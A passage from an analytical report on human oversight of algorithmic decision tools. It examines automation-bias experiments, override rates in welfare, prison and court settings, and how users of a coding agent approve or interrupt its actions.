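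Staffing is the weaker part. In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but some of them work on research funding and industrial policy. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. At that rate, ten full-time evaluators could complete roughly 16 such assessments a year, which might be enough to cover the leading developers. This estimate depends on the Commission hiring people as skilled as METR's, who could often earn far more at the companies they would examine, and on developers cooperating with a regulator as readily as with an evaluator they invited.

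National authorities have a much wider task, supervising most of the act's high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, public benefits and criminal justice. They can demand a system's documentation and training data, and its source code if other checks are not enough. Governments had until August 2025 to name these authorities, and many missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because national authorities and the technical standards were not ready.

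The act also requires each country to give its authorities adequate money and staff who understand AI, data protection and fundamental rights. The department in New York had to enforce a new kind of law without adequate money or expert staff. European governments must report to the Commission on their authorities' resources every two years, so a national parliament can at least ask how many people its regulator has hired to read what companies send.

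## Experiments on following algorithmic advice

Most AI outputs never reach a regulator or a court. The first person who could question an output is usually an overseer, such as a doctor looking at a suggested diagnosis or a probation worker reading a risk score. If overseers accept outputs without question, a forum learns very little from their approval. Psychologists have tested how people respond to automated advice since the 1990s. In some experiments people followed advice that their own instruments contradicted, and in others they ignored advice that would have helped them.

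Automation bias occurs when people follow an automated aid despite contrary evidence, or stop looking for such evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it, as when a benefits official overlooks a forged payslip that the software failed to flag. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on wrong advice that other available information contradicts, as when an official stops a family's payments because the software flagged the family, even though the file shows that they qualify.

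*Selective adherence* means following advice mainly when it fits what one already believes, including stereotypes. An official with this habit might closely check a high fraud score for a family like his own and accept the same score for an immigrant family. He would overrule the software fairly often, so his record could look like evidence of independent judgement.

Watching people agree with an aid proves little, because they might have reached the same conclusion without it. A sound test therefore needs advice that conflicts with other evidence. It also needs a group that receives the same advice from a human expert, because people may give way to any official-looking number. The effect of automation is then

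$$P(\text{follow} \mid \text{an algorithm's advice}) - P(\text{follow} \mid \text{a human expert's identical advice})$$

with the same contrary evidence in both groups. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc criticise earlier experiments on criminal risk scores for lacking both features. But even a difference of zero wouldn't show that overseers check anything, since people may defer to consultants just as readily. A forum that wants to know whether anybody examined an output should care more about how often people follow bad advice, whoever gives it.

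### Simulated flights

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best-known experiments on automation bias in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes how 80 students worked at a basic flight simulator, half with a computer aid and half with instruments alone. They had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges, and press the right button when an event occurred. The aid announced these events and told students what to do. The researchers warned them that it was highly reliable but could be wrong, and that the instruments were always right.

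The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students who had the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3%. Students with the aid also followed the wrong instructions 65% of the time, although the instruments contradicted them. Skitka adds in *Automation*, a report to NASA, that 23% of these students followed all six wrong instructions.

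The same report shows that the aid improved performance overall. The table gives the average number of correct responses (the 6.0 follows from the other figures):

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

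The aid increased correct responses by about 0.13 for each event it handled correctly and reduced them by about 0.52 for each one it got wrong. If the students had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped being useful once it failed on about one event in five. An organisation could therefore truthfully tell a forum that software had made its staff more accurate, even though people affected by the software's mistakes had less protection than before.

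On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it had been right about 94% of the time on each of the two measures. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka then tested whether people see the contrary evidence and dismiss it, or never look at it. She asked 70 students to imagine that an aircraft's computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing, and to decide which engine to shut down. This time the students could see both readings and how reliable each source was. Over 18 such choices, scored +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges, the average was 0.01, so the students showed no overall preference for the computer. They generally chose the more reliable source. Skitka concludes that people in the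 simulator had followed wrong instructions because they didn't check the gauges before acting.

Professional pilots also followed a false automated alert. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, an alert system wrongly announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. According to Aviation Today, nearly all of them still shut down an engine, then stated in a questionnaire that the alert alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire.

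Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that professional pilots describing how they had made their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. This is a serious problem for the debate phase, because an overseer who tells a court that she considered the other evidence may sincerely believe it and be wrong. The court would do better to ask for a record of what she opened and when.

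### Dutch school boards

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias and selective adherence in a government setting, and compared algorithmic advice with human advice. Participants acted as board members of a fictional school, a realistic role for ordinary citizens because school boards in the Netherlands can include parents and other volunteers. The school had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. Participants saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. Half read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants had.

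The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation. A participant might have seen something like this:

| Teacher | Predicted performance | Written evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Positive |
| B | 8 | Mixed |
| C | 6 | Negative |

Someone who followed the score would let teacher A go, and someone who trusted the evaluation would let teacher C go. Most participants chose the teacher with the worst evaluation:

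| | Participants | Followed the algorithm's low score | Followed the consultants' low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Study 2, March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Study 3, February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences among citizens could be due to chance, although the two samples together could reliably detect only differences of about five percentage points or more. The civil servants were significantly *less* likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to the childcare benefits affair, which had brought down the government a few weeks earlier. Their data give this some support, since civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms treated the two sources about equally (6.9% against 8.8%).

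These results don't show whether people use algorithmic advice well, because the task had no correct answer. All participants read that the score predicted performance with 95% accuracy, and they had no such figure for the personnel officer, yet nearly nine in ten citizens set the score aside. They may have been right to doubt it, or they may have been rejecting good advice.

### Stereotypes and the low score

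In study 2, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave the low-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or the name El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. They limited this analysis to participants of Dutch descent and repeated it with the civil servants in study 3. The figures are the shares who let the low-scoring teacher go:

| | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
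| Citizens, both kinds of advice | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, both kinds of advice | 8.3% | 5.0% |

In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiment, citizens were more willing to act on a teacher's low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name. They treat this as selective adherence to both human and algorithmic advice, because the difference between the two was not statistically significant. But nearly all of the effect came from people who thought consultants had produced the score. Among those who saw an algorithm's score, 23 of 216 let the teacher with a Dutch name go, and 22 of 189 let the teacher with a Moroccan name go. The overall effect is also only just significant, and only on a one-sided test for bias in the expected direction. The experiment supports the view that people follow advice selectively,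 but offers little evidence that they do so when the advice comes from an algorithm.

The effect reversed among civil servants, who were less likely to act on a low score for the teacher with the Moroccan name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the most plausible explanation is that the benefits affair had made officials more alert to discrimination. They also acknowledge that participants may have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially as they were invited through a panel with links to the government. Either explanation could be right. If the affair did change how officials behaved, nobody knows how long the change lasted.

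In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) found stronger evidence of selective use in an experiment with criminal risk scores. They trained a model on American court records and asked 554 people recruited online to each estimate how likely 25 real defendants were to miss their trial or be arrested again before it. Participants earned more money for more accurate estimates. All of them saw the defendant's race, which the model did not use, but only half saw the model's score.

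Green and Chen measured how far the score moved people's estimates of a defendant:

$$I = \frac{t - c}{r - c}$$

Here $c$ is the average estimate from people who did not see the score, $t$ is the average from people who did, and $r$ is the score itself. If people guess 40% without seeing the score and 50% when shown a score of 60%, then $I$ is 0.5, because the score moved the average estimate halfway from 40% to 60%.

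When the score was higher than participants' own estimates, it influenced them 25.9% more strongly if the defendant was Black. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to give Black defendants an estimate above the score. An audit of the model alone would have missed both patterns, because they arose from how people used it. But the participants were not judges, and no group received a human expert's estimate, so it is unclear whether they would have treated a probation officer's advice differently.

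Scores might also change how people weigh the aims of a decision. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, point out that decisions such as pretrial release must balance risk against other aims. A score could make officials' predictions of risk more accurate but also lead them to give risk too much weight. Comparing their predictions with what defendants later did would not reveal that excess weight.

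### Advice that matches professional judgement

People can also favour advice that fits their training, which is easier to defend than favouring advice that fits a stereotype. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers short scenarios in which suspects were fleeing a crime. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended where to intercept them. After a robbery at a cash machine, for instance, officers expect the suspects to head for the motorway in a fast car. The system recommended either a location near the motorway or one that made less sense to an experienced officer, and it explained some of its recommendations.

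Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7:

| Recommendation | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matched professional judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Went against professional judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted recommendations more when these matched what police would normally think, and they were somewhat more likely to follow advice they trusted. The explanations made no significant difference. Even when recommendations went against officers' judgement, trust was well above the middle of the scale, so Selten and colleagues go too far in concluding that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought.

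The experiment also shows little about how much the system changed officers' decisions. An officer who goes to the motorway after the system recommends it might have gone there anyway. Selten and colleagues included a group that received no recommendation, which could have helped to measure the change, but they left it out of their analysis because it was not relevant to their hypotheses.

The pattern extends beyond the police. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) reports that psychologists were more likely to accept an AI system's triage recommendations when these agreed with expert judgement. This could be sensible, since advice that contradicts what an expert knows is more likely to be wrong. But it also means that overseers are least likely to catch errors they would have made themselves. A model trained on past decisions by police officers or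 doctors may have learned those same errors.

### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

The largest effects come from medicine. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category:

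| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not compare these results with radiologists reading without AI. Some of the 12 images may have been difficult anyway, so the wrong suggestions may not explain the whole fall in accuracy, but the gap is so large that image difficulty seems unlikely to explain most of it.

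Another mammography experiment also measured where radiologists looked. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This fits Skitka's account of the simulator, in which people made mistakes because they stopped checking. A rule that the doctor must look at the image may therefore achieve little, since these readers had the image in front of them.

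### Rejecting good advice

People also go wrong by rejecting advice that is better than their own judgement. One form of this is *algorithm aversion*, which Green and Chen describe as being less tolerant of an algorithm's errors than of another person's. In their experiment, people who saw the risk score made less accurate predictions than the score alone, and would have earned more by copying it. Their opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy, and people who were more confident in their own performance tended to do worse.

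González, De Martini and colleagues found that senior police officers in Colombia rejected a correction they needed when predicting crime. The officers worked from data that captured some groups' crimes more fully than others'. Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries, but the police record 60 in one and 30 in the other because they patrol the first more heavily. Someone who takes the records at face value will conclude that the first district has twice as much crime. An algorithm that allows for the difference in recording would rate the districts equally.

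The officers largely ignored how the data had been produced and overestimated crime in the groups that appeared in it too often. When the algorithm corrected for this, the officers who made the mistake overrode its recommendations, so their predictions did not improve. The correct advice probably looked wrong to them because it contradicted the figures they could see. If more patrols then go to the first district and produce more records there, the officers will seem to have been right.

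Following bad advice and rejecting good advice can occur in the same person. Dratsch and colleagues' very experienced radiologists were swayed by many wrong suggestions, but they also chose a different category in about 18% of cases where the suggestion was right. A simple formula combines the two tendencies. Let $r$ be the share of cases in which the advice is right. Let $s$ be the chance that the overseer reaches the right answer when the advice is right, and $d$ the chance that she reaches it when the advice is wrong. Her accuracy with the aid is

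$$A = r\,s + (1 - r)\,d$$

She improves on the advice only if $A$ is greater than $r$, which means that

$$(1 - r)\,d > r\,(1 - s)$$

The left side represents the errors she corrects and the right side represents the ones she introduces. The figures for the very experienced radiologists ($s = 0.823$ and $d = 0.455$) imply that they would be about 79% accurate with an aid that was right 90% of the time. This estimate assumes they would treat a better aid the same way, but they might learn to trust it more. It also counts every wrong category as equally serious, though some would make little difference to a patient.

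The calculation shows why how often staff agree with an aid is poor evidence of how well they oversee it. As the aid becomes more accurate, staff have fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to overrule by mistake. An agency could cite frequent overruling of a very accurate aid as proof of independent judgment, even though its staff are mostly making the results worse. A forum would need to know which outputs staff overruled and whether they were right to do so.

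### Why the results differ

These experiments are less contradictory than they look, because they tested different things:

| Experiment | Contrary evidence | Comparison with human advice | Known right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the flight simulator | On gauges and a map that they had to keep watching | No | Yes |
| Dutch citizens and civil servants | In words beside the score | Yes | No |
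| Dutch police officers | Their own professional judgement | No | No |
| Radiologists with a supposed AI system | In an image that is hard to read | No | Yes |
| Online participants with risk scores | None beyond the defendant's profile | No | Yes |

None of the five has all three features. The most important difference is probably how much work it took to find and understand the contrary evidence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's participants could hardly miss it, because it was a sentence in the same table as the score. Skitka's students also showed no automation bias when they saw both readings side by side. The Dutch results therefore suggest that people do not simply dismiss evidence when an algorithm disagrees with it. They are much weaker evidence of whether an official with 40 files to finish would open the one document that contradicts a score.

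Earlier research supports this explanation. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) cites a review which found that people are more likely to trust an automated system unduly when it is harder to verify that the system is working correctly. High workload and time pressure have a similar effect. The students in the simulator had to work the joystick throughout, whereas people answering a survey can usually take their time.

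Experience gives an overseer more knowledge with which to recognise bad advice, which probably explains why very experienced radiologists did best when the suggestion was wrong. But it also makes her beliefs firmer, and the Colombian officers' beliefs led them to reject a correction. Whether experience helps therefore depends partly on whether professionals in that field find out when they are wrong. A radiologist may learn from a later biopsy that she missed a cancer, while a police officer who sends patrols to the wrong district may never learn of the burglaries elsewhere.

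A system's stated accuracy seems to affect deference less than a record of correct advice. Dutch citizens set aside a score described to them as 95% accurate, while radiologists followed a system that had just given them ten correct suggestions in a row. Romeo and Conti likewise report that a more accurate system can make automation bias more likely, because users stop examining its output. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that officials may become more deferential as they get used to algorithms that perform well. Their experiment could not test this, because each participant made only one decision, in a survey about an invented tool, rather than using a real one every day for years.

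The stakes were also mostly hypothetical. One exception is *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a field experiment on real pretrial decisions. It reports preliminary data on what happened when a judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score used in American courts. The score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. There were some signs that it made them more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky, but it had no substantial effect on racial differences.

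The small overall effect might mean that the judge ignored the score, or that the two usually agreed. Either way, Green and Chen's finding on race among online participants did not clearly carry over to this court. Real stakes could make people more careful, but could also push them towards whichever decision is easier to defend. A judge who releases someone despite a high score may expect more criticism if that person reoffends than a judge who followed the score.

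The published evidence may overstate how often people over-rely on AI. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, but they searched for terms such as "automation bias" and "over-reliance" and excluded work that did not address them. Their review is useful for learning what makes over-reliance worse, but it can't establish whether over-reliance is more common than rejecting good advice, because many experiments on rejection would not have met its criteria.

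### From scores to written advice

The advice in these experiments was mostly a score, a category or a location. Officials and doctors now also use language models, which write out their advice and can give reasons for it. Experiments with other kinds of AI system give little evidence that reasons help an overseer notice a mistake. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), retired police officers and members of the public used a predictive policing system that gave explanations in text, pictures or both. The combined explanations increased the officers' trust without improving their decisions, and no type of explanation helped people judge when to trust the system. Romeo and Conti found that explanations that are too technical or too simple can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about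 AI.

A language model can also change what evidence the overseer sees. An official who receives a risk score can still compare it with the applicant's file. If she asks a language model to summarise a 200-page file and recommend a decision, the summary may be the only evidence she reads. Every sentence in it could be accurate, and it could still omit the letter that should have decided the case. Errors of omission are therefore the greater danger, and she can rule them out only by reading the file, which she was trying to avoid. The Dutch school-board experiment could not detect such errors because it put the contrary evidence next to the score. A better test would leave a decisive document out of the summary and count how many professionals went back to the file and found it.

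## How often officials and users overrule a system in practice

Outside the laboratory, a forum is most likely to see the *override rate*, the share of a system's outputs that overseers change or reject. A low rate doesn't prove that staff accept outputs without thinking for themselves unless somebody knows which outputs were wrong.

### Offices where staff rarely disagree

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a questionnaire and a scoring formula to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that about a third were assigned to the third profile, which excluded them from most forms of help, and that they could not appeal. The counsellor who conducted the interview could change the profile the software suggested.

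According to a 2015 labour ministry document, counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, and 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one. The average counsellor had 234 unemployed clients in 2014. If each client went through the process once, counsellors made one or two changes each on average, or about three among those who made any. Tarkowski's *Poland* also cites official data putting the share of profiles changed below 1%. A later estimate was higher, but below 4%.

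These figures include only open disagreement. The software filled in eight of the 24 answers from existing records, and the counsellor chose the other 16 from lists that the client couldn't see. The list of reasons for having trouble finding work didn't include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought the lack of an address put employers off. Some counsellors also chose answers with the resulting profile in mind. If a counsellor did this and then accepted the result, the software recorded agreement.

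Staff could also accept a profile without trusting the tool. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44% of job-centre staff called the tool useless in their everyday work. Many staff treated the computer as the final decision-maker, while others treated its answer as one part of a broader assessment. Either group could produce an override rate close to zero.

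Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate several risks, including the risk that a prisoner will reoffend or break the terms of temporary leave. About 750 staff work with it daily, and about 100 of them are validators, who check whether the calculated risk level fits the information their colleagues entered. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, a justice department official says validators agree with the tool's result in at least 95% of cases.

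That is an official's estimate, and nobody outside the government audited the tool in its first eleven years. Some agreement is also built into the procedure, because psychologists and social workers interview the prisoner and enter their assessments. The score therefore includes much professional judgement before a validator sees it.

### Courts and prisons where people disagree more often

Canadian prison staff depart from their tool much more often. The Custody Rating Scale suggests a security level for each offender, and the final level matches it 75% of the time, according to testimony published by openparliament.ca. For Black offenders, staff chose a lower level than the scale suggested in 16% of cases and a higher one in 9%. The override rate alone would not show whether staff mostly moved people to stricter or less strict prisons.

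American judges also depart from risk scores fairly often. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a trial in which judges who received the Public Safety Assessment followed its recommendations 70% of the time. Several other studies in the review found frequent overrides.

| Tool | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Polish job-centre profiling, reported in 2015 | Profiles that counsellors changed in the software | 0.58% changed |
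| RisCanvi, Catalan prisons | An official's estimate of how often validators reached the same risk level | At least 95% the same |
| Custody Rating Scale, Canadian prisons | Final security level compared with the scale's suggestion | 75% the same |
| Public Safety Assessment, American courts | Recommendations followed by judges who received them in a trial | 70% followed |

It would be a mistake to rank these workplaces by how independent their staff are. The Polish figure counts changes in a log, while the Canadian one compares a suggestion with a final decision. Agreement also isn't the same as influence. Suppose a score recommends release for 80% of defendants, and a judge who never looks at it also releases 80%. Even if their choices were unrelated, they would agree in

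$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$$

of cases. Real judges would probably agree with the score more often than that without looking at it, because they see the same criminal records.

*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) draws on interviews with 23 judges and other criminal justice officials in Pennsylvania about the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which the state introduced in 2020. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, calling it "useless" and "a waste of time". Even strong supporters of risk assessment criticised it. A comparison of the judges' decisions with the tool's recommendations would still find plenty of agreement.

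Override rates can also change over time. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk assessment when deciding on bail. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that judges initially changed how they set bail but gradually returned to their old habits, and that the share of defendants released rose only slightly. Measuring compliance only in the first few months would have overestimated the law's lasting effect. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite her work among studies whose results are consistent with selective adherence.

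A better measure of influence is how often people change their minds after seeing a system's advice. In a laboratory study covered by *Man and machine*, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. Few workplaces could measure this, because staff usually see the output before recording their own view.

### The same override rate from two different overseers

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and two overseers, Anna and Ben, each review all of them and override 30. Anna overrides only wrong outputs. Ben picks his 30 at random, so on average he catches

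$$30 \times \frac{50}{1{,}000} = 1.5$$

errors. If each output is a yes-or-no answer, overriding a wrong one corrects it and overriding a correct one creates a new error:

| Per 1,000 outputs | Anna | Ben (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs overridden | 30 | 30 |
| Errors caught | 30 | 1.5 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 0 | 28.5 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 48.5 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 20 | 77 |

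Anna and Ben can both truthfully report an override rate of 3%, even though Anna removed more than half of the errors and Ben increased the number of wrong decisions. A higher rate wouldn't necessarily be better. If Ben overrode 100 outputs at random, he would catch five errors and create 95.

To tell Anna from Ben, a forum needs two other figures:

$$\text{catch rate} = \frac{\text{wrong outputs overridden}}{\text{all wrong outputs}}, \qquad \text{false override rate} = \frac{\text{correct outputs overridden}}{\text{all correct outputs}}$$

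Anna rejects 60% of the wrong outputs (her catch rate) and none of the correct ones (her false override rate). Ben rejects 3% of each. An overseer whose two rates are equal is no more likely to reject a wrong output than a correct one, however many she rejects overall.

To calculate these rates, an agency has to find out which outputs were wrong, including the ones nobody questioned. It could ask an independent examiner to decide a random sample of accepted cases again without seeing the system's output. About 2% of the outputs Anna accepted were wrong, compared with 5% of Ben's. In a sample of 400 accepted cases from each, the examiner would probably find about eight errors for Anna and 20 for Ben, which is usually enough to tell the two apart. The agency would have to pay for 800 extra decisions, but it would learn far more than from counting overrides.

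The examiner also needs a standard for what counts as wrong, and some systems don't have one. The Polish labour ministry adjusted its formula for profiling unemployed people so that about 60% would fall into the middle profile and 20% into each of the others. It didn't estimate anybody's chance of finding work. A counsellor who overrode the formula might have given a client more suitable help, but nobody could check the original profile against a correct answer.

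AlgorithmWatch reports that, according to data published in 2014, more than four in five predictions of reoffending by an earlier version of RisCanvi did not come true. Staff could not be expected to catch all of these errors, because a medium-risk prisoner might well not reoffend, and a validator could not have known this in advance from his file. A useful test would count the outputs that the evidence available at the time showed to be mistaken.

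### When the errors are known

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who took calls about possible child abuse or neglect used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to display incorrect scores in some cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) compared the workers' decisions with the displayed scores and the scores they should have seen, and found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong.

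This is good evidence that the workers were checking something, because a general tendency to defer to the tool or to distrust it would not easily explain it. The workers had the original information and time to look at it, and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. New staff who have only ever worked with a score might do worse. The study is also retrospective, so the researchers could not control which cases the fault affected. The lower rate of agreement also doesn't mean that workers caught most of the bad scores.

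Judges' overrides look less successful. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail decisions in an American court where judges could depart from an algorithm's recommendation. Simply counting outcomes would have misled them, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have offended if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could use differences in the judges' strictness to help estimate how detained defendants would have behaved.

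In a study of 62 judges, 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, seemingly because they made better use of information it lacked and reacted less to dramatic recent events. *Man and machine* treats this explanation as suggestive because the sample was small.

A judge may detain or release somebody for reasons other than the chance of misconduct, such as the effect on a defendant's children, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that most judges should follow the score. But if a court defends a risk tool by saying that judges will correct its mistakes, a forum should ask whether the judges can recognise those mistakes.

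The Dutch probation service has an unusual chance to answer that question about its own staff. Because the inspectorate identified the swapped formulas in OxRec, the service could recalculate the scores and find the wrong ones. If the old files survive, it could then check whether probation workers departed from the wrong scores more often than from the right ones, much as the Allegheny study did. This would be a fairly direct test of the service's claim about professional judgement.

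### Why staff accept outputs they doubt

Research on overseers has mostly looked for faults in how they think. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish job centres, argues that this neglects the conditions in which they work. It identifies four kinds of influence on oversight: policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology. An official who has trained herself to resist automation bias may still accept nearly all of a system's output if she has no time to check it.

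Polish counsellors had little time for each profiling interview. The average interview took 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions the counsellor had to answer. In 2015, 69% of interviews took no more than four minutes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe an understaffed office that handled 60 to 70 people a day at about seven minutes each. Those interviews alone would fill a working day, leaving no time to look into an odd result. Interviews often lacked privacy because other staff worked in the same room, so clients may have left out facts that would have changed the result.

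Counsellors also had to type a justification if they changed a profile, but not if they accepted it. The software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes, and the ministry could inspect them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska see the justification requirement as one reason overrides were so rare.

The UK Home Office built a similar imbalance into Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that recommends which immigration cases officials should act on. Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since written reasons help a manager or court examine an unusual decision. But it doesn't require reasons for accepted recommendations, which is where an unnoticed error would be.

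The threat of blame can deter officials from overruling a system more than paperwork does. Martínez Cristóbal examines RisCanvi and VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. He argues that professionals have set aside their own judgement partly because they fear liability. An officer who lowers a score just before an attack has to explain why she overruled a warning. If she leaves a score that is too high, she wastes some police time but probably won't face an inquiry.

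A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let $q$ be the official's own estimate of the chance that an output is wrong. Accepting a wrong output costs her $b$ in blame, overriding a correct one costs her $B$, and writing the justification costs her $t$ in effort. If she cares only about these costs, she will override when

$$q\,b > t + (1-q)\,B, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{t + B}{b + B}$$

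If a wrong override and a wrong acceptance bring equal blame, and overriding takes no extra paperwork, an official overrides any output that she thinks is more likely wrong than right. Now suppose that a wrong override brings five times as much blame as a wrong acceptance, with $B = 10$ and $b = 2$, and that the paperwork adds $t = 1$. She then overrides only if she is more than $11/12$, or about 92%, sure that the output is wrong, so she would accept an output even if she were 90% sure that it was wrong.

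Real officials also care about the people in front of them, so few will behave this cynically. In the Canadian figures, staff lowered the security level of Black offenders more often than they raised it, so blame doesn't always decide the matter. But the model shows that workplace rules can lead an official to defer even when she correctly judges that the system has made a mistake. Training her to be more sceptical would achieve little, because she already recognises the mistake.

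Even a successful override may not protect the person it was meant to help. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes reports of several Catalan cases in which the evaluation team lowered a prisoner's high RisCanvi score and gave reasons, but prosecutors cited the original score to oppose release. These cases would count as successful corrections in an override rate, although the original score still mattered at the hearing. Teams that see this happen may also decide that a careful justification isn't worth writing.

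The Pennsylvania judges could ignore a tool they disliked, whereas the Polish counsellors worked inside software that monitored disagreement. This probably explains part of the gap between the two groups, though the tools and decisions also differed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also suggest that automation may act as a "moral buffer", making people feel less responsible because the system seems to be in charge. That would encourage even officials who were unlikely to be blamed to defer to the system.

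### Users who approve an AI agent's actions

Many people now oversee AI systems even though it isn't part of their job. A user of a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can have it ask permission before it changes a file or runs a command, and can approve or refuse each request. The user can also turn on automatic approval so that the agent works without asking.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission requests. It had also found that new users ran the agent with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work an agent does between one user message and the next.

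One interpretation is that users have largely stopped checking. After approving hundreds of harmless requests, a person may start approving them without reading, and then turn the requests off because they only slow her down. This would resemble the radiologists' reliance on suggested categories, except that the user can remove the checking step.

Anthropic favours a different explanation, that experienced users supervise by watching the agent work and stepping in when it goes wrong, rather than by approving each routine step. A senior programmer similarly checks a junior colleague's finished work without approving every keystroke. On this view, permission requests are a poor form of oversight because users must review harmless actions as well as dangerous ones.

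The approval rate doesn't show which of these readings is right. If one request in 100 were harmful, users who refused seven in 100 might have caught every harmful one or none of them. The rate also excludes sessions with automatic approval, where users aren't asked. If the least careful users are the first to switch the requests off, the remaining users will look more careful on average, even if none of them has changed how they review requests.

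The rise in interruptions is better evidence for Anthropic's view, because a user who has stopped paying attention has little reason to interrupt. But interruptions are counted per turn, so the comparison depends on how long the turns are. Suppose a new user's turns contain ten actions on average and an experienced user's contain 20. The new user then interrupts 0.5 times per 100 actions and the experienced user 0.45 times, so the apparent increase disappears. People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety, such as remembering something they forgot to mention. The experienced users may also have been different from the start, since people who disliked how the agent worked may have given it up early.

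The risk of approving an agent's actions automatically depends on what the agent can do. A programmer who reads the finished code and runs the tests can reverse a bad edit, so she may lose little by approving edits automatically. But if the agent sends an email or deletes the only copy of a customer database, stopping it a minute later won't undo the action. A sensible user might therefore approve edits automatically but separately review actions she can't undo, and an average approval rate across all requests would not show whether she did.

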